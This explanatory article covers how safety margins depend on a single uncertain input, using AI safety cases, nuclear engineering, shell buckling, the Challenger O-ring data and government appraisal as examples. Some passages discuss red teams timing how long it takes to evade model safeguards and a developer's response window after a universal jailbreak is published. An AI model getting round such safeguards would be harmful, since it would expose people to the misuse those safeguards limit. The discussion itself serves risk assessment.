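# Sensitivity of safety margins to a single uncertain parameter

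## What is a safety margin, and when does it depend on one input?

A safety margin is the distance between the estimated value of a risk, a capability or a physical quantity and the threshold beyond which people no longer accept a system as safe. Structural and nuclear engineers have long used such margins, and AI developers now rely on them to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

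Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. An organisation has built an AI system for process analysis and set a risk threshold of 0.25. The system's risk score, based on testing and field data, is 0.18. This is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. The margin is 0.07, or 28% of the threshold.

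The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much 0.18 would change if one of its inputs were wrong. An error of a fifth in a single input might change the score to 0.19 or to 0.40. Lee and colleagues wrote the example only to illustrate statistical reasoning, and they warn that such reasoning is sensitive to biased data and assumptions of independence. Elsewhere they list sensitivity analyses among the evidence for a threshold argument, but an organisation could follow the example exactly without doing a sensitivity analysis.

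Written out, the margin is

M(x) = T − g(x)

where T is the threshold, x is the list of inputs and g is the calculation that turns the inputs into an estimate. A positive M puts the estimate on the safe side, and M = 0 puts it exactly at the threshold. (For a quantity that must stay high, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, the signs swap.) In the example T is 0.25 and g(x) is 0.18, while x does not appear at all.

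Reactor engineers arrived at nearly the same formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) starts from the "difference or ratio in physical units" between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. Because nobody knows either value precisely, engineers normally measure from the regulator's acceptance criterion to the calculated result. Regulators set the criterion conservatively because the point at which damage begins is uncertain, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007). A margin of zero therefore need not mean failure. For example, the metal cladding around the fuel can approach its 1,200°C criterion while the fuel still holds a shape that water can cool.

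Nuclear practice is also stricter about the estimate. An OECD paper on accident analysis counts a margin as adequate if a conservative or bounding prediction stays under the criterion. Lee and colleagues do not specify whether their 0.18 is a bounding figure or a best estimate, which is the value an analyst thinks most likely, with no caution added. If it is a best estimate, the 0.07 margin has to cover every error in the calculation, whereas with a bounding figure the margin is in addition to the caution already taken.

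### Difference, ratio and time

Analysts can state a margin as a difference, a ratio or a length of time, and the same margin can look large in one form and small in another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an objective under which a system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million a year. Suppose a developer estimates that probability at one in a hundred million. The table compares this invented estimate with the 0.18 example. Its last column also assumes, again for illustration, that the estimated risk doubles every four months.

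| Case | Estimate | Threshold | Difference | Ratio | Time until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Lee and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.39 | 1.9 months |
| Invented estimate, objective from Buhl and colleagues | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000009 | 10 | 13.3 months |

The top row has by far the larger margin when measured as a difference but much the smaller one when measured as a ratio, because a true value 39% above the estimate would use it up, whereas in the other case the true value could be almost ten times the estimate. Which form is more informative depends on how the estimate tends to go wrong. A thermometer may be off by a few degrees, so a difference suits it. Estimates of rare harms are products of several guesses and tend to be off by a factor, so a ratio suits them better. Percentages also need a stated base, because the top row's gap is 28% of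 the threshold but 39% of the estimate.

A margin expressed as time also depends on the rate of change. If the risk doubles once a year instead of every four months, the margin in the top row grows from 1.9 months to 5.7, even though the estimate and the threshold stay the same.

### Margins in frontier AI

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the natural place to look for a margin is the safety case. Buhl and colleagues use the term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. A developer typically writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. It has four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. In a quantitative case,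 T comes from the objectives, much of x comes from the evidence, and the arguments have to justify g.

The width of the margin does not determine how much confidence the argument needs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), writing as engineers of critical systems such as aircraft flight control, point out that these systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale to that level of rigour. A 28% gap that would satisfy the owner of an office tool may be worth very little in a safety case about mass casualties.

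Developers mostly set their thresholds on capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The distance from a test result to such a threshold is a **capability margin**. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the idea in words: the company could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.)

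In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues suggest sizing a capability margin with two buffers. The first covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The second covers improvement from additional training. Once gains in the model's capability have used up the buffers, the developer must write a new case.

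A capability margin works as a safety argument only while the model lacks the dangerous ability. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, judged that arguments from capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show instead that actual harm will stay low. The relevant margin is then the **risk margin**, the gap between the harm the developer expects and the harm it is prepared to accept.

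That requires someone to state how much harm is acceptable, and companies have been slow to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework described unacceptable scenarios qualitatively but set no maximum amount of risk. It scored the framework 20% on defining risk tolerance. Companies have a respectable reason for holding back. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

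Because of that compromise, a capability threshold can miss changes outside the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds stand in for risk and often neglect external factors such as the threat landscape. If the number of people trying to misuse a model doubles, its risk margin shrinks even though its capability margin is unchanged.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what the calculation behind a risk margin can look like. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm. The yearly risk in any given scenario is

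R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t hours or days of work, and f(t) describes how much time such people are willing to put in. The developer computes R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without any assistant. The difference is the assistant's contribution, and the risk margin is the threshold minus that difference. Safeguards enter through p(t). If getting round them costs a novice extra weeks, the same chance of success takes longer to reach, and fewer people will persist.

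Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask how long the developer would have to respond if someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any request as though it had no safeguards. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to climb past the threshold. They assume the developer needs one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, which leaves a **time margin** of two months.

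In nuclear plant fire protection, Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* derives a "time margin" from the time available before an undesired end state and the time operators need. The components include the delay before a cue reaches the operators and the time they take to diagnose the problem and carry out the response.

### The key parameter and its breakpoint

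A safety margin depends on one input when that input is the only one whose plausible values can remove the margin. An input's breakpoint is the value at which the margin is zero while every other input stays at its best estimate. A key parameter is an input whose plausible range includes values that remove the margin, again with the others at their best estimates.

In an invented example, a developer expects 20 misuse attempts a year, estimates that each has a 0.9% chance of success, and puts the damage from a success at 100 units. Expected harm is 20 × 0.009 × 100 = 18 units a year, and the accepted limit is 25.

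| Input | Best estimate | Breakpoint | Plausible range | Key parameter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 27.8 | 17 to 23 | No |
| Chance of success | 0.9% | 1.25% | 0.3% to 3% | Yes |
| Damage per success | 100 | 139 | 90 to 110 | No |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the breakpoint for each is 39% above its best estimate. The chance of success is the key parameter because its range is wide enough to reach its breakpoint, not because it has a special role in the formula. With attempts and damage both at the top of their ranges, expected harm is 22.8 units and the margin still holds, whereas a success rate of 3% alone raises expected harm to 60 units.

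In the time margin of Clymer and colleagues, the breakpoint for the developer's response is three months, and the breakpoint for the speed of harm is one month. They acknowledge that the one-month response is an arbitrary stand-in, and that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Whether the speed of harm is a key parameter depends on the kind of attack, so a developer could have a two-month margin against one threat and no margin against another.

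Choosing a plausible range for an input depends greatly on whether the input has been measured imprecisely or not at all. Lee and colleagues give an example of imprecise measurement in their case study of an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. Over 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the AI reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, against an acceptance threshold of 5%. If that rate is a simple share of 200 independent cases, its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the margin of 2.2 points is a little under two standard errors. That margin is not wide, but its uncertainty can be calculated. Testing more synthetic tenders would reduce the error, but it would not show how closely synthetic tenders resemble real ones.

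The misuse model contains both sorts of input. A red team, which the developer pays to try to defeat the safeguards, can measure how long evasion takes. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success and the time that attackers will invest, and further red-teaming does not improve those estimates. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution wherever a safety case is highly sensitive to its details.

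When an input hasn't been measured, its range is a matter of judgment. An analyst who chooses a narrow range can remove a key parameter from the list without changing any best estimate. The breakpoint gives more protection against this because it depends on the threshold, the formula and the other inputs, not on the chosen range. If the margin disappears at a success rate of 1.25%, a reviewer can ask whether 1.25% is believable without having to trust the range.

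Some unmeasured inputs could be measured with modest effort, most obviously the response time. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has guidance on the manual actions that operators take during a fire, and its criteria include timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. Clymer and colleagues likewise suggest that AI developers run drills before deployment, which would replace the arbitrary month with an observed figure. The number of people who will attempt an attack next year is much harder to estimate, because no drill reproduces it.

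## Why can a small error in one input remove a large margin?

In the invented misuse example above, expected harm rises in proportion to each input, so it takes a 39% error to use up a 39% margin. Many safety calculations are much more sensitive to their inputs. A dent shallower than the wall is thick can remove most of a thin metal shell's strength, and cold weather had a similar effect on the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger.

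### Slope and elasticity

The slope of a calculation is how much its result changes per unit change in an input. If the result changes linearly with the input, the error that removes the margin is the margin divided by the slope. With a slope of 0.7, it takes an error of 0.1 to remove a margin of 0.07, but with a slope of 7, an error of 0.01 is enough.

For risk estimates that tend to be off by a multiple, a more useful measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the input. If the result is the product of several inputs, each has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is constant at e and the threshold is r times the estimate, an error in the input by a factor of r^(1/e) removes the margin. A tenfold margin is therefore removed by a tenfold error when e is 1, a 2.2-fold error when e is 3, and a 26% error when e is 10.

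Elasticity usually changes as the input changes, so a figure calculated at the best estimate may not hold for values further from it. Elasticity can also depend on the length of the forecast. When a quantity grows exponentially, as some measures of AI capability do, its elasticity with respect to the growth rate rises with each year of the forecast.

### Repeated exposure

If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is

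1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure per attempt | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 63% |

Elasticity is close to 1 at the top of this table and lower at the bottom, so repetition does not magnify a proportional error in p. But the values of p that matter are too small for ordinary testing to tell apart. For example, if a developer accepts a 5% chance of any failure in 1,000 uses, the breakpoint for p is 0.0051%. To show with 95% confidence that p is below that, a tester needs about 58,000 attempts without a failure. With only 1,000 such attempts, the tester can rule out only values above 0.3%, and at 0.3% the next 1,000 uses would have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

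The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as a universal jailbreak, the chance of seeing none is higher than the formula gives, but when failures do occur, many occur together.

### Tails

Many calculations state a margin in standard deviations. With a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean leaves a 0.13% chance of crossing it. At two standard deviations the chance is 2.3%, so shrinking the margin by a third raises the risk 17-fold. The margin can shrink this much if the true mean is one standard deviation higher than assumed, or if the true standard deviation is one and a half times the assumed one.

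The crossing probability is more sensitive when the margin is wider. Its elasticity is about 10 at three standard deviations and 26 at five, and moving the threshold from five standard deviations to four multiplies the probability by 110. Very small probabilities from a normal distribution are therefore less trustworthy than moderate ones.

The probability of an extreme value depends on the shape of the distribution far from the data. If the distribution is normal, the chance of a value at least three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.13%. If an analyst knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality allows a chance of up to 10%. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the distribution is normal, and observations near the middle do little to test that assumption.

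### Cliff edges

A cliff edge is a point at which a small change in an input causes an abrupt, severe change in the outcome. Water just below the top of a sea wall may do no harm, but slightly higher water can disable the backup power behind it, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011. On the safe side of the edge, the outcome may barely change with the input, so an analyst who measures sensitivity there will find almost none. The useful measure is the distance from the input's current value to the edge, and finding it requires knowing how the system works.

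Feedback can make a system that otherwise responds smoothly change abruptly once an input passes a threshold. In *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) describe how a bank can absorb ordinary price movements until a large fall forces it to sell. The sale lowers prices, which causes further losses and further sales at this bank and others. Their example is Société Générale, which discovered a trader's unauthorised positions in January 2008 and sold roughly $70 billion of stock-index futures in three days. They argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less.

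### Small flaws in thin shells

Some structures have no safe flat region at all, because sensitivity is greatest at the design value itself. The standard example is a thin shell, such as the wall of a rocket's fuel tank, which can buckle under compression. Warner Koiter worked out the theory in 1945. In its simplest case, with a single buckling shape, the collapse load obeys

(1 − λ)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) × √|b| × δ × λ

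where λ is the collapse load as a share of the load that a perfect shell would carry, δ is the depth of the flaw divided by the wall thickness, and b measures how sensitive the structure is. As *imperfection sensitivity from Koiter asymptotic theory* explains, a more negative b means greater sensitivity.

For small flaws, the fraction of strength lost grows with the two-thirds power of δ. If b is set to −1 for illustration, a flaw one-thousandth of the wall thickness reduces strength by 1.9%, a flaw of one-hundredth by 8%, and a flaw of one-tenth by 32%. Making the shell ten times more accurately therefore reduces the loss only about fourfold. The slope of the curve is infinite at δ = 0, so the predicted strength is most sensitive to error when an engineer's best estimate is "no flaw".

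Real shells can be more sensitive to flaws than this formula suggests. Hutchinson (2010), in *Knockdown factors for buckling of cylindrical and spherical shells*, identifies cylinders compressed end to end and spheres under outside pressure as the most sensitive, because many buckling shapes become possible at the same load and interact. Very thin cylinders have buckled in tests at about a fifth of the theoretical load, and Hutchinson calculates that a flaw slightly shallower than the wall thickness is enough to cause that reduction. Wagner et al. (2025), in *Structured chaos*, report experiments in which the measured load was more than 70% below the theoretical load.

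Designers allow for this by multiplying the theoretical load by a "knockdown factor" taken from the lower edge of the test results. Without one, a shell that could in theory carry three times its working load might collapse at 60% of the working load. The sensitivity also depends on how the load is applied. Hutchinson cites seven spherical segments that carried tension in one direction and compression in the other and buckled at 38% to 67% of the theoretical load. So in some designs, engineers can reduce the sensitivity as well as add strength to cover it.

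### Curvature and the average risk

The slope gives the effect of a single error, but the average effect of uncertainty depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose an analyst thinks a threshold is equally likely to be two or four standard deviations away. At the average distance of three, the chance of crossing it is 0.13%. But the chances at two and four are 2.3% and 0.003%, which average 1.1%, more than eight times as high.

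This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If f is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and X is an uncertain input, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the average. The reason is geometrical. A straight line that touches the graph at the average input never rises above the graph. The average along that line is exactly f(E[X]), so the average along the graph cannot be lower. For moderate uncertainty the gap is roughly half the second derivative of f times the variance of X, which means that doubling the spread of the input quadruples the gap.

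When the calculation is linear, the average input gives the right average risk, so the gap is zero. The analyst still has to use the average rather than the most likely value. Suppose the lowest, best and highest estimates of the chance of success in the invented misuse example (0.3%, 0.9% and 3%) were equally likely. Their average would be 1.4%, and expected harm would be 28 units, which is above the limit of 25 even though the best estimate shows a margin of 7.

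When harm levels off as an input rises, uncertainty about that input makes the average harm lower than the harm at the input's average value. For example, the chance of at least one failure in repeated attempts levels off as p, the chance of failure per attempt, rises, because it cannot exceed 100%. With 1,000 attempts and p at 0.1%, that chance is 63%. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average chance is 43%.

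Taleb and colleagues propose a quick test for curvature, adapted from methods that options traders use to find hidden exposure to volatility. The analyst runs the calculation three times, at a chosen value a and at equal distances d on either side:

H = [f(a − d) + f(a + d)]/2 − f(a)

If f measures harm, a positive H means that a bad surprise adds more harm than an equally large good surprise removes. For a quantity such as bank capital, where more is better, a negative H indicates the same asymmetry. When the input is equally likely to be a − d or a + d, H equals the gap in Jensen's inequality.

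Taleb and colleagues applied the test to simulated recessions at 12 large American banks. A conventional stress test, which computes the margin under one chosen severe condition, ranked the bank they call Bank 4 ninth by loss of capital, at 2.8 percentage points. They then shifted credit growth, credit losses and income together by two mean deviations in each direction. The bad shift lowered Bank 4's capital by a further 10.9 points, while the good shift raised it by 4.2. Bank 4 ranked fourth by curvature. They also found favourable curvature at some banks, where credit losses shrank the assets they had to hold capital against.

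Taleb and colleagues present H as more robust than the loss estimate itself, since a model that gets the level wrong may still show correctly whether losses are accelerating. This holds only under certain conditions, including that the model's bias does not change sign. H can also miss steep or sudden changes in loss. It is zero for a steep straight line and at the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where the slope is greatest, and it does not detect a jump just beyond a + d. The researchers suggest repeating the test with other distances, but acknowledge that there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

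### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up less than two minutes after launch, killing everyone on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch.

The night before the launch, staff at NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, spent three hours discussing how cold would affect the O-rings. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the discussion by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who analysed the launch in 1989. A chart of past flights showed only those with O-ring damage. Because damage had occurred at both low and high temperatures, the participants concluded that the record gave no evidence of a temperature effect, although some still wanted to wait for warmer weather.

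Including the missing flights shows a link between low temperature and O-ring damage. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists all 23 flights for which data existed. At least one O-ring was damaged on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* gives coefficients for a similar model. With the joints leak-tested at 200 pounds per square inch, it is

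ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the chance that hot gas erodes the main O-ring in one joint and t is the joint's temperature in °F. The table below works out p from this equation, together with its slope and the curvature test for an error of 10 degrees either way.

| Temperature | Chance of erosion per joint | Rise per degree of cooling | H for ±10°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 2.7% | 0.4 points | +4.1 points |
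| 60°F | 13% | 1.9 points | +10.8 points |
| 53°F | 33% | 3.8 points | +7.6 points |
| 49°F | 49% | 4.2 points | +0.4 points |
| 31°F | 95% | 0.7 points | −6.3 points |

The curve is steepest at about 49°F, just below the coldest earlier launch, but H, the result of the curvature test, is close to zero there. At 31°F, H is negative because the chance of erosion is already so high that it can't rise much more. An analyst who looked only at H would prefer 31°F to 60°F, so the test has to be used alongside the estimate of risk.

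Erosion of the main O-ring did not by itself destroy a shuttle, because each joint had a backup ring. The National Academies' calculation multiplies the 95% by a 29.2% chance that gas then gets past the main ring and a 28.6% chance that it erodes the backup. This leaves q, the chance that an eroded backup ring fails. With six joints, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.079q)^6

or 11% if q is 0.25 and 39% if q is 1. For an invented limit of 1% per launch, the breakpoint for q is about 2%. Nobody had evidence that the backup was that reliable. Earlier flights had eroded a backup ring in this type of joint only twice, and a Thiokol engineer had warned in July 1985 that its success in such a case would be a "jump ball".

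The seals' performance may also have dropped abruptly in the cold. In a chart from the night before the launch, Thiokol warned that cold rings would take longer to seal, and that beyond some threshold the backup might not seal at all. A calculation that uses the same q at every temperature omits this effect.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and at least a 2% chance if NASA had waited for 60°F. They used only data available on the night before the Challenger launch, but those data provide little information about 31°F. For example, on one flight at 75°F, gas blew past two O-rings without eroding them, and analysts can reasonably count that as damage or leave it out. Simonoff fitted the curve both ways. His coefficients give an 82% chance of damage per O-ring at 31°F with the flight included and 96% without it. At 60°F, the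 chances are 14% and 12%, respectively.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reanalysed the erosion data with six models. Five nearly coincide over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, but their average estimates of the chance of erosion at 31°F range from 54% to 97%. The sixth assumes that temperature has no effect and gives 5%, but the data are strong evidence against it. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's 90% interval for the chance of erosion had been 50%–100%. Draper widened it to 33%–100% by allowing for the choice of model.

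*Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step from 53°F to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation." It describes logistic regression and related methods as inherently deficient for forecasting outside the range of the data, and argues for explicitly including experts' engineering judgment in the calculation.

Their objection is a good reason to distrust the 95%, but it weakens the case for waiting much less. Draper reports an analysis by Michael Lavine that needs no particular curve and assumes only that joints fail independently and that cold never makes erosion less likely. On those assumptions, the best-fitting chance of erosion at 31°F is anything from 33% upwards, because two of the six joints had eroded at 53°F. Even 33%, used in the National Academies' chain with q at 0.25, gives about a 4% chance of losing a joint on a single launch.

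The temperature was uncertain too. According to the U.S. House of Representatives (1986), Thiokol calculated after the accident that the joint nearest the tail had been at 16°F, partly because the liquid hydrogen in the fuel tank had cooled it overnight. In the erosion formula, those 15 degrees raise the chance only from 95% to 99.6%. If the backup ring had a sealing threshold, the same 15 degrees could have determined whether it sealed.

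## How do analysts find the value at which the margin is gone?

To find a breakpoint, an analyst writes the margin as a function of one input, decides how far that input could plausibly vary, calculates the margin across that range, and solves for the input value at which the margin is zero. The analyst can then estimate the chance that the true value lies beyond the breakpoint and what a better measurement would be worth. Economists, medical statisticians and epidemiologists use versions of this method under different names.

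### Writing the margin as a function of one input

An invented example, much simpler than the misuse model of Clymer and colleagues, can go through every step. Suppose a harmful project takes 60 days with an unprotected AI model, and a safeguard adds E days. People give up at a steady rate, so the share still working after t days is exp(−t/30). The share who persist to the end is

s(E) = exp(−(60 + E)/30)

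The developer accepts a share of up to 3%, which makes the margin

M(E) = 0.03 − exp(−(60 + E)/30)

The developer's best estimate of E is 90 days. At that value, the share is 0.67%, and the threshold is about 4.5 times as large. Without the safeguard, the share would be 13.5%, so the developer has no margin unless E is large enough.

Writing the formula down also shows that this analysis holds fixed the 60 days, the rate at which people give up, and the exponential shape of the curve. A different shape would move the breakpoint.

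### Justifying a range

The analyst should base the range on evidence about the input and set it before calculating the breakpoint. Someone who knows that the margin disappears at 45 days can easily find reasons why E could not be less than 50.

*A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* (Mason, Grieve and colleagues, 2020) shows how to collect expert judgment systematically when nobody has measured the input. Its example is POPPI, a British trial of psychological support for patients in intensive care. The researchers expected about a fifth of survivors not to return the six-month questionnaire, and the trial's data could not show how those patients were doing.

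The team therefore planned from the start to ask experts, and identified 113. Each expert who took part used three sliders, one for the most likely average score among the missing patients and one for the uncertainty on each side of it. This let experts show that they were fairly sure the score was no better than some value but much less sure how bad it might be. They also explained their reasoning in writing, which helped the team exclude people who had misunderstood the task. That left 59 usable questionnaires. The team recommends giving each expert equal weight, and also repeating the analysis with the views of the most sceptical and the most enthusiastic experts.

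The trial had found no benefit from the support, and this conclusion held up. One weakness is that the team settled the detailed rules for excluding answers after seeing the answers, which Mason and colleagues acknowledge departs from their own advice.

An AI developer could question experienced red-teamers in the same way. It would need to ask about the average delay for the people it is worried about, not for the red-teamers themselves. Suppose the red-teamers' answers put E between 40 and 140 days.

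### Sweeping the range and solving for the breakpoint

The next step is to calculate the share at a series of values.

| Days added by the safeguard | Share who persist | Threshold divided by share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 90 | 0.67% | 4.5 |
| 120 | 0.25% | 12 |
| 140 | 0.13% | 24 |

Analysts deliberately extend the sweep below the plausible range, because a sweep that stopped at 40 days would have missed a breakpoint at 38. A sweep also shows whether the curve crosses the threshold more than once, which would mean there are several breakpoints.

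The table puts the breakpoint between 40 and 60 days. Setting M(E) to zero and rearranging gives the exact value:

E = −30 × ln(0.03) − 60 = 45.2

So the margin disappears if the safeguard adds only 45 days, half the best estimate. A 4.5-fold margin in the share amounts to a twofold margin in E. Since 45 days is within E's plausible range of 40 to 140, E is a key parameter.

Many risk models are simulations that analysts can't rearrange to solve for the breakpoint. They can instead take one value on each side of the breakpoint, test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the breakpoint, and repeat. If the starting values are 0 and 90 days, seven rounds locate the breakpoint to within a day. A fine enough sweep can also find it, and *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* treats the two approaches as compatible.

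Extrapolating from the slope at the best estimate does not work here, because the slope doubles with every 21 days lost. At 90 days, losing one day raises the share by only 0.022 percentage points. If that rate stayed constant, the share would be 2.7% with no safeguard at all, and the developer would wrongly conclude that no error in E could remove the margin.

### The chance of being beyond the breakpoint

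A breakpoint of 45 days is more worrying if E might well be 40 than if 40 is barely conceivable. Suppose the evidence equally supports two possibilities: the safeguard works as intended and adds 140 days, or attackers find a shortcut and it adds 40. The average of E is still 90 days. Because of Jensen's inequality, the average share is higher than the share at 90 days, but at 1.8% it is still under the threshold.

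The true share is either 0.13% or 3.6%, with an even chance that it is over the 3% limit. An analyst who reports only the average of 1.8% will still report a margin, because 0.13% is much further below the limit than 3.6% is above it.

The table compares four beliefs about E, all with an average of 90 days.

| Belief about E | Average share | Chance that the true share is over 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 140 days, equally likely | 1.8% | 50% |
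| 0 days (10% chance) or 100 days (90% chance) | 1.8% | 10% |
| Any value from 40 to 140 days, equally likely | 1.0% | 5% |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 30 days | 1.1% | 7% |

The top two rows have the same average share, but in one the developer has an even chance of slightly exceeding the limit, while in the other there is a one-in-ten chance that the safeguard is useless and the share is 13.5%. An average of 1.8% alone guarantees only that the chance of exceeding 3% is at most about 62%.

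An average is the right measure if the developer has set its limit on expected harm, or if it has many independent safeguards whose errors tend to cancel out. With a single safeguard, every attacker faces the same E, so nothing offsets a bad value. If the 3% limits the actual outcome, the analyst has to report both the average and the chance of exceeding 3%.

The chance of a breach also depends on the shape of the belief about E. In the third row, E has the same limits as in the first, but the chance falls from 50% to 5% because only a small part of the range lies below 45 days. An analyst who has a range but no good reason to prefer one shape should show the result for several shapes.

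### What a better measurement is worth

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, notes that research, evaluations of earlier schemes and pilot studies can reduce uncertainty. A study is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision, and the breakpoint helps analysts judge when it could.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that releasing the model causes the developer a loss of 10 units if the true share is over 3% and no loss otherwise. Holding the model back to strengthen the safeguard causes a loss of 4 units either way. If E is equally likely to be 40 or 140 days, the expected loss from release is 5 units, so the developer should hold the model back.

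With a perfect test, the developer would know which case it was in. Half the time it could release with no loss, and half the time it would hold back at a loss of 4, for an average loss of 2, so the test is worth up to 2 units. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 1 unit. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the expected loss from release after a reassuring result is still 4, the same as from holding back.

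The test only has to show whether E is above or below 45 days. Learning whether E is 100 or 140 would have no value for this decision. Suppose the developer pays red teams to get around the safeguard, their times scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 40 days, and the developer releases only if their average is over 90 days. One team is then worth about 1.5 units, and three more teams add only another 0.5 in total.

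Measurement is also worth less when a breach is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that E is below the breakpoint, the developer would release without a test, with an expected loss of 0.5. Even a perfect test would reduce that loss by only 0.3.

### Switching values in government appraisal

The Green Book calls a breakpoint a "switching value", the value of a key variable at which an option stops being worth the money. HM Treasury tells officials to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option and to include them when they present the shortlist.

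HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary scheme called Option Willow. It costs £2 million to set up, and over five years its benefits exceed all its costs by about £582,000 in present value. If the set-up cost rose to £2,582,000, or 29% more than planned, the net benefit would be zero. Officials can find this cost by algebra or by trying numbers in a spreadsheet.

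The same document tests increases of 20% and 40% in the cost of equipment, labelling the second the "worst" scenario. The net benefit falls to £507,000 and £432,000 respectively. Each 20% takes off £75,000, so equipment would have to cost about 155% more than expected to remove the net benefit. Officials should check the set-up cost first.

Past projects can help analysts judge whether a 29% overrun is plausible. HM Treasury gives 66% as the upper-bound allowance for optimism in the capital costs of non-standard civil engineering projects. If Willow were such a project, a 66% overrun would turn its net benefit into a loss of £738,000.

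HM Treasury also suggests looking for the point at which another shortlisted option becomes more attractive, which can come well before the preferred option's net benefit reaches zero. Similarly, a developer comparing two safeguards could find that one is still under the threshold at a value of E where the other is already the better choice.

Officials can use the method in reverse when they cannot put a price on a benefit. They work out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the scheme to break even, and then judge whether it is likely to be worth that much.

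### Tipping points in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, the unknown input is often how patients with missing results would have fared. The main analysis typically assumes that they fared like similar patients whose results are available, but the trial data cannot confirm this. In a tipping-point analysis, statisticians assume progressively worse results for the patients with missing data until the conclusion changes.

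In a hypothetical trial, treated patients score 3 points better than untreated ones, but scores are missing for a fifth of the treated group. If those patients did δ points worse than the main analysis assumes, the true benefit is 3 − 0.2δ, which reaches zero when δ is 15.

Researchers have to decide whether the conclusion changes when the result loses statistical significance or when the estimated benefit reaches zero. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from 1 to 5 points and keeps its width as δ rises. Its lower end reaches zero at δ = 5, so the result loses significance long before the estimated benefit reaches zero. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* also allows a third definition, in which the effect falls below a clinical threshold that the researchers chose beforehand. It recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest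 difference that matters to patients.

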